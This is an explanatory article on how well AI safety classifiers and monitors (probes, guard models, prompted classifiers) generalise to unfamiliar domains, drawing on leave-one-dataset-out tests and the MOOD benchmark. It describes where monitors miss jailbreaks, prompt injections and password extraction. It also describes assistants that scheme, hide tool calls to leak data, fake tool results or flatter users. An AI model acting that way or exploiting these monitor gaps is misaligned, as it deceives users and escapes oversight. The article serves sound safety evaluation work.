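# Do safety classifiers hold up on domains and genres absent from their training data?

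## What safety classifiers are and what counts as unfamiliar

A safety classifier is an automatic system that labels text or actions as harmful or harmless. Companies that offer AI chatbots and agents run classifiers alongside the main model because a model trained to refuse harmful requests still complies with some. *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, a post by Claude's developer, Anthropic, compares a classifier to the system that labels email as spam. As with spam, developers can train the classifier on only a sample of what people will later write. Input that differs systematically from that sample is unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), and a classifier that does well on familiar input may do much worse on it.

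Some safety classifiers check the request, and others check the answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes classifiers that check requests to Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026. When one detects a restricted biology question, the system hands the question to a less capable model. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) reports that most production systems now use both kinds of classifier, and requests and answers need separate labels. A request for arson techniques is harmful, but the answer may be a refusal or an account of how investigators examine a fire. A harmless question about pesticides can draw an answer that turns into a synthesis route several paragraphs in.

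Classifiers can also check what an AI agent does. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a classifier that reviews riskier steps, such as shell commands and web requests, before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to approve a bad action. The company made this check the default on several plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a controlled study in which the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers saw, while the 1,053 testers caught 13.6%.

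### Four kinds of classifier

Among classifiers that read text, small fine-tuned ones take the least compute to run. Engineers take a small language model, often with a few hundred million parameters or fewer, and train it further on labelled examples until it outputs the right label. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a current one with 0.3 billion parameters, trained on WildGuardTrain, a public collection of labelled prompts and responses. Some are built for a single harm. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), the hate-speech classifier MetaHateBERT caught only 16% of the harmful text across eight categories of harm. It caught only 20% in the hate-speech category, so its narrow purpose explains only part of the low overall rate.

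Guard models are language models fine-tuned to act as safety classifiers, and most are larger than other classifiers. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and checks both prompts and responses, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. Other widely used guard models include WildGuard, Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. They also learn from labelled examples, but language models now write and label many of those examples. For Qwen3Guard, Qwen (2025), Alibaba's model team, generated prompts from keywords and seed examples, paired unsafe prompts with similarly worded safe ones, and had several of its own models vote on the labels. The votes matched human labels with an F1 score above 0.9 (the measure is explained below). *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) generates its training examples from a written constitution that lists restricted and permitted content.

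A probe does not read text at all. It takes the activations of the model it watches, meaning the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes a message. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest design multiplies the activation vector xⱼ of each of the n tokens (words or pieces of words) by a learned weight vector w and averages the results:

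score = (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ

Training a probe means learning only w and an offset, again from labelled examples. Because the main model computes the activations anyway, the best probes need less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of a full language model doing the same job. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* also reports that probes and external text classifiers catch partly different things, which is a reason to run both.

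To make a prompted classifier, a developer gives a general language model a written policy and asks it whether a text breaks that policy. The classifier needs no labelled examples and relies on the model's general training and the wording of the policy. The DeepMind study used Gemini 2.5 Flash this way, and the first version of Claude Code's check used Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard falls between a prompted classifier and a guard model, since OpenAI trained it to apply whatever policy a deployer supplies. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still do better, and that gpt-oss-safeguard is slow and expensive to run on everything. Developers therefore often combine different kinds of classifier. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues built, a probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain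 ones to a language model. The language model handled fewer than 10% of the messages, and the cascade still missed fewer harmful ones than the language model alone.

### Measuring the two errors

A classifier can miss something harmful or flag something harmless. Most classifiers output a score and flag anything that scores above a set threshold. The table shows invented results for one classifier at four thresholds, on 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful messages.

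| Threshold | Harmful flagged (of 100) | Harmless flagged (of 1,000) | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 5 | 40% | 0.5% | 89% | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 20 | 70% | 2% | 78% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 85 | 80 | 85% | 8% | 52% | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 95 | 300 | 95% | 30% | 24% | 0.38 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Going from 0.7 to 0.3 catches 25 more harmful messages at the cost of 280 more false alarms. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 70 out of 90 at a threshold of 0.7. F1 combines precision and recall in a single number:

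F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Papers on guard models mostly report F1, sometimes multiplied by 100. F1 depends on the mix of harmful and harmless cases in the test, which is a weakness that matters for deployment. Suppose the same classifier, still at 0.7, is run on 100,000 harmless messages instead of 1,000, which is closer to ordinary traffic. Recall and FPR stay the same, but the classifier now raises 2,000 false alarms for 70 correct flags, and F1 drops from 0.74 to 0.06.

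AUC, the area under the curve of recall against FPR, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.94, but the same classifier misses 60 of 100 harmful messages if its operator can tolerate only five false alarms per thousand. AUC can also hide the effect of unfamiliar input. If a new genre lowers every score by the same amount, harmful cases in that genre still rank above harmless ones and AUC within the genre stays the same, but many harmful cases fall below a threshold fixed in advance.

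For that reason, some researchers fix the FPR first and then report recall. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) choose a threshold t such that P(S(x) > t) = 0.01, where S(x) is the score of a familiar harmless conversation x, and keep t unchanged on unfamiliar conversations. This is close to what a deployer has to do, but the 1% FPR holds only for familiar harmless conversations, so the FPR on unfamiliar ones must be measured separately.

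Real systems show the same trade-off. Claude Code's check has a fast first stage that leans towards blocking and a slower second stage that rechecks whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic found that the first stage alone had an FPR of 8.5% on real traffic and missed 6.6% of dangerous actions. With both stages, the FPR fell to 0.4% and the miss rate rose to 17%. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 real cases. Guard models that output labels can also be made more or less strict. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", and Harsh and colleagues found that counting it as unsafe raised recall from 47% to 84% but lowered precision from 89% to 69%.

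Harsh and colleagues rank models by recall because they consider a missed harm worse than a false alarm. That is reasonable for the most serious harms, but false alarms cause problems too. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between models, whose users wanted to depend less on Claude partly because its safeguards kept interrupting them.

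### Three kinds of novelty

A classifier can score well on one dataset and badly on another for three different reasons, which call for different remedies. The gap alone therefore does not show that the classifier failed to generalise.

One kind of unfamiliar input is a familiar harm in a new form. Someone makes a request the classifier has learned to flag, but in another language, in legal jargon or in the middle of a very long document. The right label stays the same. Errors here often come from a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to harm. Lenin and colleagues found one in their own guard for answers. In its first training set, 141,599 of the 144,721 unsafe answers were harmful from the first token, so the guard could do well by judging the question and ignoring the answer. When they tested it on pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer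 to the same question, it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. A second round of training on 106,043 answers aimed at the guard's own errors, including many that turn harmful partway through, helped raise its average F1 on six benchmarks from 72.8 to 83.6.

A new kind of harm is a different problem from an unfamiliar domain or genre. Suppose a classifier is trained on labelled examples of violence, hate and weapons, then applied to a conversation in which an assistant conceals a failed tool call from its user. The labels don't cover this sort of deception, so the classifier can catch it only if some broader notion of harm carries over from its training. But a miss may simply mean that the training data never identified such deception as harm, in which case adding a category and some examples may fix it.

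The third cause is a new rule about what counts as harm, and here the classifier may not have made a mistake. Qwen points out that guard models and safety datasets often follow conflicting policies. In Qwen's own tests, when the largest Qwen3Guard treats controversial prompts as unsafe, it scores an F1 of 91.4 on Aegis, a safety dataset from Nvidia, and 68.9 on ToxicChat, a set of real user queries to a chatbot. When it treats them as safe, the scores are 76.0 and 82.8. The model and the texts are the same in both cases, so changing only where the line falls moves F1 by about 14 or 15 points and reverses which dataset looks harder.

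The labels in the test can change in the same way. Most of the texts that Harsh and colleagues used carry an automatic toxicity score, and they had to decide which scores count as harmful. Raising that cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced the harmful share of the benchmark from 91% to 25%. This lowered Qwen3Guard's precision from 97% to 34%, although its outputs did not change.

A familiar harm in a new form is the only pure test of generalisation, because it is the only case where the training labels already settle the right answer. Comparisons between datasets usually mix differences in form, harms and labelling rules. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) compares copies of one guard design trained on different datasets. The copy trained on WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard, reaches an F1 of 88.9 on WildGuard's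 own test and 69.3 on ToxicChat, where the copy trained on ToxicChat reaches 83.7. Training data clearly matters, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether the WildGuardMix copy does worse on ToxicChat because of the way real users write, harms absent from its training data or ToxicChat's labelling rule.

### Ordinary unfamiliarity and deliberate evasion

Unfamiliar input is also different from input designed to get past a safeguard. OpenAI defines jailbreaks as adversarial prompts intended to circumvent a model's refusals. A pharmacist who writes in clinical abbreviations is not trying to circumvent anything, even if the classifier has never processed such a message. For ordinary unfamiliar input, recall on a fair sample is a decent forecast of recall on the next thousand messages of the same kind. But someone who keeps trying until a message gets through is looking for the classifier's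 misses, and average recall is a poor guide to how long that will take.

The remedies also differ. Kramár and colleagues test long inputs and multi-turn conversations separately from jailbreaks and automated attacks. Their new probe designs helped with long inputs, but their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

### The problem of unknown training data

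A tester has to know what a classifier trained on to call an input unfamiliar. For published guard models this is often impossible. Qwen3Guard trained on more than 1.19 million samples, which Qwen breaks down by language and by prompt or response, but not by genre or source. Shieldstral trained on 54.1 million, according to Lenin and colleagues. The model card for Llama Guard 4, which DeepInfra's *Llama Guard 4 12B* reproduces, describes a blend of data from two earlier Llama Guards with added multilingual text and sets of images. A tester with harmful requests written as poems, for example, cannot tell from such descriptions whether the model has already trained on hundreds like them.

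More openness about training data helps, though it can also reveal that a test is less novel than it looks. *ExpGuard* (2026) lists 48,783 prompts and 37,976 prompt-response pairs in WildGuard's training corpus, and anyone can search the public version for overlaps. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) includes a guard model from the Aegis project in its comparisons and tests it on several benchmarks, including Aegis. The paper openly treats this as a test on familiar data, but a score like this is easy to overlook once it is averaged with results from many other benchmarks.

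Researchers can know what a classifier's safety training contained if they train it themselves on restricted data and test it on what they left out, as Feng and colleagues do with several kinds of misbehaviour. They do not control what the underlying language model was trained on before that, so they have to assume, as Feng and colleagues argue, that a classifier learns what counts as harmful mainly from the later training. The result also concerns a research classifier, which is usually smaller and more narrowly trained than the products companies deploy.

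The alternative is to write new test material and run the published guard models on it. This tests the actual product, but the material may not stay unfamiliar, because developers can train their next model on it once it is published. The writers must also label their examples by the rule the classifier was trained to apply. Otherwise, a low score may only reflect a disagreement about policy.

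## Testing on datasets left out of training

Public datasets make it easy to control which material a classifier never trains on. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on 17 of 18 datasets, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The datasets contain about 105,000 prompts, of which 47% are labeled "malicious". That label covers direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, prompt injections, and attempts to extract hidden information such as a password. A prompt injection is text that tries to override an AI system's instructions. An indirect one sits in material the system processes for its user, such as an email or the output of a tool. The harmless prompts include emails from the company Enron and ordinary chatbot instructions from the Dolly dataset.

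Many of these prompts are attempts at evasion, but nobody adapts them to the probe. As Fomin notes, the study therefore measures how well a probe performs on a new collection of prompts, not how well it withstands an attacker.

For each prompt, Fomin recorded a language model's activations at the last token of the user's message. In Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, these are 4,096 numbers. The probe, a logistic regression, turns these numbers into a score between 0 and 1. Fomin repeated the experiment on Google's Gemma-3-27B and on the 4-billion and 2-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen-3.5.

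### Two ways to split the data

In five-fold cross-validation, the usual method, the tester shuffles all the prompts together and divides them into five parts, or folds. The tester trains a probe on four folds and tests it on the fifth, repeating this until every fold has been tested. No test prompt is in the training data, but other prompts from the same dataset are. If the prompts in a dataset share a layout, the probe can learn that layout in training and use it to score the test prompts.

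Leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO) separates whole datasets instead. The tester sets aside one dataset, trains a probe on all the others, scores only the dataset set aside, and then starts again with a new probe and the next dataset. For dataset Dᵢ in a collection D, the result is

LODOᵢ = Metric(f₍D∖Dᵢ₎, Dᵢ)

where f₍D∖Dᵢ₎ is the probe trained on everything except Dᵢ, and the metric can be accuracy, recall or AUC. Fomin merged one dataset of 114 prompts into a closely related one, which left 17 rounds. The method comes from research on domain generalisation, which studies classifiers that must work on data from new sources. Later evaluations of safety classifiers, including *Gate AI* (2026) and *CorrectGuard* (2026), also leave out one dataset at a time.

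### Results on unseen datasets

On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing. It was 0.997 on separate test sets from the same sources as the training data, so testing on new samples from familiar sources did not reveal the drop. The other three models also had AUCs above 0.99 in cross-validation, but with LODO the AUC was 0.920 on Gemma, 0.845 on the larger Qwen and 0.829 on the smaller one. Fomin reports drops of 8.0 to 16.5 points.

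The average hides large differences between datasets. Six of them have official test sets, which allow a direct comparison on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Dataset | Content | Accuracy when familiar | Accuracy when left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and injections, half harmless | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | Password extraction, all malicious | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
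| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and role-play, 60% harmless | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | Company emails, all harmless | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | Injections, 63% harmless | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | Context manipulation, 70% harmless | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, so the gaps are approximate.

Recall differed widely between two left-out datasets with similar content. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, and each stayed in the training data when Fomin left out the other. Recall was 90.8% on AdvBench but 42.8% on HarmBench. Reading the activations a few tokens later, at the end of the formatted prompt, raised recall on HarmBench to 65.0% but cut recall on a dataset of injected emails from 71.4% to 29.1%. When Fomin left out both AdvBench and HarmBench, recall on the pair fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

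Results varied most on InjecAgent, a dataset of injections hidden in the output of an agent's tools. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the injections, and the probe on the smaller Qwen detected none. In a partial test on the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, recall was 28.7% at one layer and 64.8% at another. A deployer who tests a probe on one language model therefore learns little about how well the same method will work on another.

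Even the 98.9% is hard to interpret, because every prompt in InjecAgent is malicious. A probe that flagged all tool use would score 100%, and none of the five entirely harmless datasets contained tool use that would reveal this. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) repeated the test with 29 datasets, including two of harmless tool use. Its linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught all of InjecAgent but also flagged 92.7% of one harmless tool-use dataset and 99.6% of the other. A more complex design, which weighs all the tokens in the prompt, flagged only 0.5% of the first but 97.2% of the second, and caught just 56.1% of InjecAgent.

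### How much of the fall comes from the measurement

Fomin's method of calculating the overall AUC may exaggerate the fall. An AUC requires both malicious and harmless prompts, but 11 of the 17 datasets contain only one kind. Fomin therefore pools the scores from all 17 probes and calculates a single AUC from the combined list. Most of the comparisons in that list are between scores from two different probes. If one probe scores every prompt 0.2 higher than another would, the pooled ranking can be wrong even when each probe ranks its own prompts perfectly.

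Montoya Perez, Airola and colleagues (2018), in *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis*, explain the problem by writing a score as f(i) = g(i) + c, where g(i) depends on the case i and c is a constant that can change each time the classifier is retrained. Pooling scores across folds compares scores with different constants. Calculating an AUC within each fold and averaging the results avoids this.

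The error can also have a consistent direction. Leaving out Mosscap, which is all malicious, reduces the malicious share of the training data from 47% to about 41%, while leaving out Dolly, which is all harmless, raises it to about 52%. A classifier that leans towards the average of its training data will therefore give Mosscap lower scores and Dolly higher ones, which is the wrong way round. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, simulated the extreme case of leaving out one example at a time. On random data, where the AUC should be 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23.

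Large folds weaken the effect, but folds with a single label can preserve some of it. *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026), an eye-tracking study in which each participant was either a native or a non-native reader, reports an average pooled AUC of 0.41 with shuffled labels and unbalanced folds. Fomin weighted the training so that malicious and harmless prompts counted equally overall. This offsets the change in their shares but not other differences between the probes.

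In the 29-dataset study, pooling the seven datasets with both labels lowered the linear probe's AUC from a within-dataset average of 0.814 to 0.796. The more complex probe's AUC fell much further, from 0.918 to 0.810. Fomin's main probe is linear, so pooling probably accounts for only a small part of its 8.4-point fall, although the two studies differ in data and training.

Pooling does not affect the accuracies in the table, but the threshold does, and Fomin fixed it at 0.5. The threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on Jayavibhav. On Jayavibhav, using 0.5 instead of the best threshold lowered F1 by less than one point, so the gap there, the largest in the table, is mostly a failure to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. On BIPIA, a set of emails, code and tables with injected instructions, using 0.5 lowered F1 by 17 points. The classifier also separated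 malicious prompts from harmless ones poorly on BIPIA, where the AUC calculated within the dataset was only 0.655.

These figures are strong evidence that performance really does drop. Like most comparisons between datasets, they don't show which kind of novelty caused the drop.

### Shortcuts and dataset identity

Fomin's explanation starts with the datasets that contain only one class. All the Enron emails are harmless, for example, so anything typical of company email, such as a header, predicts the right label. A probe could do very well in cross-validation by recognising which dataset an example came from, but this would help much less on a dataset it had never trained on.

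To check whether the activations reveal a prompt's source, Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset each prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the original activations and 96.6% using features from a sparse autoencoder, while random guessing among the 18 datasets would be right 5.6% of the time. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts the activations into a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given token. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as role-play. Image collections are also easy to tell apart. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), a network identified which of three large collections an image came from with 84.7% accuracy. Fomin's results show that the activations contain information about a prompt's source, but a safety classifier doesn't necessarily use it.

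Fomin then looked for features whose importance depended on a single dataset. The measure, called coefficient retention, is

rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

where wⱼ is the weight of feature j in a probe trained on everything and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset i is missing. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, 1.9 without Dolly and 0.2 without Jayavibhav, and at least 1.9 without any other dataset. Its retention is 0.2 / 2.0 = 0.1, because the measure takes the worst case. A negative value means that the weight changed sign.

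Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) on Gemma. Llama's share rises from 14% to 56% as the cut-off moves from 0.3 to 0.7. Eight of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active about as often on harmless prompts as on malicious ones. The other six were active mainly on malicious prompts, so a simple check of whether a feature correlates with the label would have missed them.

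A feature can also have low retention without being a shortcut. The Mosscap dataset accounts for six of the shortcuts and contains nearly all the attempts to extract a password. A feature that correctly detected such attempts would lose most of its weight without Mosscap, so it would be counted as a shortcut.

Removing the 14 features lowered the average AUC on the datasets with both labels only from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

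Researchers at other institutions have found better evidence that probes can rely on form. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate one malicious dataset from one harmless one, then had a language model replace the harmful content of the malicious prompts while keeping their grammar and length. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe trained on AdvBench correctly accepted only 20.6% of the harmless new versions. When these were paraphrased, it accepted 96.0%, so the original phrasing had evidently triggered most of the false alarms. However, a probe trained on two datasets has an easier shortcut than one trained on 16, so we can't infer from this experiment how much of Fomin's gap has the same cause.

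### Seven remedies

Fomin tried seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on the source of their data. The first six used Llama-3.1-8B, where accuracy across all the left-out datasets started at 81.8%.

| Remedy | How it works | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | Penalises features from which a second classifier can name the dataset | +0.4 |
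| Removing dataset directions | Deletes the 16 directions in the activations that best identify datasets | −1.75 |
| Weighting by dataset size | Gives prompts from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| Milder weighting by size | Does the same less strongly | −0.5 |
| Weighting by attack type | Balances the types of attack | −0.8 |
| Class balancing | Balances malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 or −0.1 |
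| Removing shortcuts, on Gemma | Sets the 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

Some of the small average changes combine large gains and losses on individual datasets. Domain-adversarial training raised accuracy by 13 points on BIPIA and lowered it by 9 on Mosscap. Fomin found no settings that were both better and stable, though the search was not exhaustive. Still, disappointing results are common in this field. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared eight popular specialised methods with ordinary training on image datasets, and ordinary training did at least as well.

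Removing the directions that identify datasets did the most damage. Each activation vector has 4,096 dimensions, and the method removes the 16 directions most useful for telling datasets apart. When Fomin removed 16 random directions instead, accuracy changed by only 0.02 points on average. The chosen directions contained 9.2% of the safety probe's weight vector, measured by its length, compared with 0.4% for random ones. Removing them therefore also removed information the probe needed. Recall on InjecAgent fell by 34.4 points, while recall on the injected emails rose by 21.4.

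Some overlap was likely given how the benchmark is built. A classifier can tell AdvBench from Dolly by detecting harmful requests, because AdvBench contains only harmful requests and Dolly contains none. A method that removes everything identifying the dataset will therefore remove some of the harm signal too. Datasets that each contain both harmful and harmless requests would make a fairer test of this remedy.

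Adding training data does not reliably help either. With 29 datasets instead of 18, recall on HarmBench was almost unchanged at 43.0%, while the false positive rate on OpenOrca, a set of harmless instructions, rose from 2.0% to 39.1%. David and colleagues also trained their probe differently, so the extra data may not have caused the rise.

A later method had more success. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) adds a short instruction after the user's message, asking the language model to classify that message. The probe reads the activations at the end of the instruction, and the system discards the instruction before the model answers. This raised the average AUC over nine left-out datasets by 3.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B and by 0.6 points on a Qwen model. By this measure, the meaningless labels A and B worked almost as well as "malicious" and "benign". But with the FPR fixed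 at 1%, the real labels raised recall on HarmBench from 24.2% to 44.8%, while A and B lowered it to 4.5%.

### Comparison with published classifiers

Fomin also compared the probe on Llama-3.1-8B with three text classifiers. Prompt Guard 2 is a small fine-tuned classifier from Meta, and Llama Guard 3 is one of Meta's guard models. The third, a prompted classifier, is Llama-3.1-8B itself, instructed to label each prompt safe or unsafe. The table shows each classifier's recall next to the probe's, with the probe's threshold set to match that classifier's FPR on the harmless datasets.

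| Type of attack | Prompt Guard 2 | Probe, 0.4% FPR | Llama Guard 3 | Probe, 3.0% FPR | Prompted Llama | Probe, 4.4% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 45.8% | 97.4% | 63.9% | 85.8% | 67.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 55.6% | 60.0% | 62.7% |
| Indirect injections | 37.3% | 20.5% | 27.4% | 60.4% | 7.1% | 64.9% |
| Injections in tool results | n/a | 24.3% | n/a | 87.9% | 21.5% | 94.5% |
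| Password extraction | 100.0% | 11.5% | 15.2% | 54.1% | 31.8% | 63.4% |

Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of indirect injections, compared with 20.5% for the probe, and also did far better on jailbreaks and password extraction. Fomin's conclusion that the probe leads on indirect attacks at equal false positive rates holds against Llama Guard and the prompted Llama, but not against Prompt Guard 2. Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard have no score for injections in tool results because their input formats cannot represent the tools, a limit that matters for records of AI agents.

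The comparison is weak evidence of how well the published classifiers generalise. Llama Guard scores low on injections mostly because Meta trained it for a different task, detecting harmful content in conversations, at which it easily beats the probe. Even when the dataset under test was left out, the probe had trained on other collections of attacks, including injections. The published classifiers, meanwhile, may have trained on some of the test datasets.

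Fomin also has a commercial interest in this part of the study. Zenity Labs lists Fomin as a researcher at Zenity, a security company, and Fortune (2026) describes Zenity's product as real-time monitoring of what AI agents do, in contrast to tools that screen requests and answers. A finding that existing guards cannot cover agents favors that product. The main result is less favorable to Fomin, since it lowers the scores of Fomin's own probes, and Fomin has published the code. But both follow-up studies also come from Zenity, which makes the independent work by Wang and colleagues more valuable. Their probes also scored above 98% on familiar data. When they trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B with a different malicious dataset, its recall on HarmBench was between 7.5% and 29.0%, depending on the training dataset.

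### The wording of a prompted classifier's instructions

The prompted Llama's poor score on indirect injections depends heavily on its instructions. Fomin tried four versions of the instructions on 10,054 prompts, a mix of indirect injections and harmless text. With the original instructions, the model caught 11.0% of the injections with an FPR of 1.4%. Mentioning indirect injection by name raised recall to 23.5% and lowered the FPR to 0.5%. Including three worked examples brought recall to 46.0% and the FPR to 3.5%. Telling the model to act as a security analyst raised recall to 93.0%, but the FPR rose to 18.9%, and the model flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in BIPIA. The probe caught 68.2% of the injections with an FPR of 3.4%.

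Changes that leave the policy alone can matter just as much. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested prompted classifiers on XSTest, which includes harmless questions containing alarming words. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 97% of the harmless cases, but only 33% when the experimenters swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". The same swap moved Qwen2.5-7B only from 21% to 16%, so the extreme sensitivity may be particular to some models. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), the measured rate of harmful answers varied by up to 24.2 points when the same judge used 12 versions of its instructions. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a case in which a DeepSeek model labelled an agent's actions safe three times in a row, then unsafe after the same policy was rewritten to put an exception about authorisation first.

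A prompted classifier has no labelled training set to leave a dataset out of, but its developer can still fit the instructions too closely to familiar examples. If the developer tests several versions on a new dataset and picks the best, that dataset is no longer a fair test. David and Fomin found early signs of a similar problem in the instructions they added for probes, where wording tailored to one benchmark did worse on other genres.

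## Testing on kinds of misbehaviour left out of training

Leave-one-dataset-out testing withholds one collection of prompts from training, but the remaining collections often contain the same kinds of harm. Feng and colleagues instead withheld whole kinds of misbehaviour. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), combines a narrow training set with seven test sets, each built around a failure that the training set is meant to lack. Most of these failures are things an AI assistant does, such as lying about a failed tool call, rather than things a user requests.

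The training set has 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, with prompts from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. One language model wrote replies with a specified level of harmful intent, and a second scored how harmful each reply actually was. That score determined the label. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families on these conversations to make guard models. They set each guard model's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on 2,160 new safe conversations similar to those in the training set.

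### Recall on the seven withheld kinds

The table shows the results for the guard built on Gemma 2 9B. The third column comes from an audit of the training data.

| Withheld kind | What the assistant does | Matches in training data | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling replies | Subtly pushes users towards actions that harm them | 7.8% | 82.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters users and confirms what they believe | 0.3% | 49.9% |
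| Jailbreaks | Answers requests disguised to get past safeguards | 2.9% | 46.3% |
| Scheming | Plans harm in its written reasoning and tries to avoid detection | 0.4% | 37.1% |
| Hidden tool calls | Uses tools without telling the user, for example to send out private data | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Missing tools | Pretends that a tool exists or that a failed call succeeded | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Insecure code | Writes code with security flaws | 0.6% | 0.0% |

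The same guard had a recall of 90.8% on familiar harm. Feng and colleagues give an average of 38.8% across the test sets, but the individual results average to that only if familiar harm is included as an eighth set. The average for the seven withheld kinds is 31.3%. The benchmark's public page, *MOOD Bench Leaderboard*, describes its overall score as a mean over the unfamiliar sets, but its 38.8% also includes the familiar set. Unless stated otherwise, the averages below cover only the withheld kinds and are therefore lower than the published ones.

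### The leakage audit

The experiment works only if the withheld kinds of failure really are missing from the training data. To check, Feng and colleagues gave a language model a written description of each kind and had it look for matches in samples of the training and test conversations. In each test set, between 92.8% and 100% of the sampled conversations matched the description. In the training sample, the match rate was below 1.5% for five of the seven kinds, but it was 2.9% for jailbreaks and 7.8% for controlling replies. If that sample was representative, about 6,600 training conversations matched the description of controlling replies.

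The paper attributes most matches in the training data to mistakes by the judging model, but the examples it prints don't support that explanation because they are all test conversations that the judging model rejected. Controlling replies also had by far the highest recall, possibly partly because of leakage. Leakage is unlikely to explain the 49.9% recall on sycophancy, where only 0.3% of the training sample matched.

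Some of the descriptions are also too loose to confirm that a test conversation is harmful. The one for jailbreaks covers only the form of the user's message. One published example pairs a disguised harmful request with a reply that contains only general facts about aircraft navigation. A guard that passes this conversation is arguably right, but the benchmark counts it as a miss. A conversation can also match the description for missing tools if a tool call returns an error, even if the assistant reports the error honestly. The audit therefore can't show how many of the misses are labelling errors.

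### New harms and new forms of known harm

Most of the jailbreaks make familiar kinds of harmful requests in a new form. Controlling replies are even closer to the training data, since a model also wrote the unsafe training replies with harmful intent. Scheming falls in between. In the published example, the assistant plans in its reasoning to get an angry driver hurt. The harm is familiar, but the training data hardly ever shows an assistant planning it.

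The sycophancy examples are more mixed. In one, the assistant congratulates a user who claims to have murdered 13 people, which resembles familiar harm. In another, it tells a user, with lavish praise, that spark plugs usually need no calibration before installation. The training labels don't treat flattery as unsafe, so a guard that passes the second conversation is applying the rule it learned.

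Insecure code differs from the training data in both the type of harm and the format. The published example is a database query for a car maintenance app, written so that an attacker can tamper with it. A recall of 0.0% could mean that the guard cannot detect any harm in code, or only that it was not trained to treat careless code as harmful. MOOD contains no plainly malicious code, which would help separate these explanations, and no threats in conversations with tool calls, which would do the same for the two tool sets.

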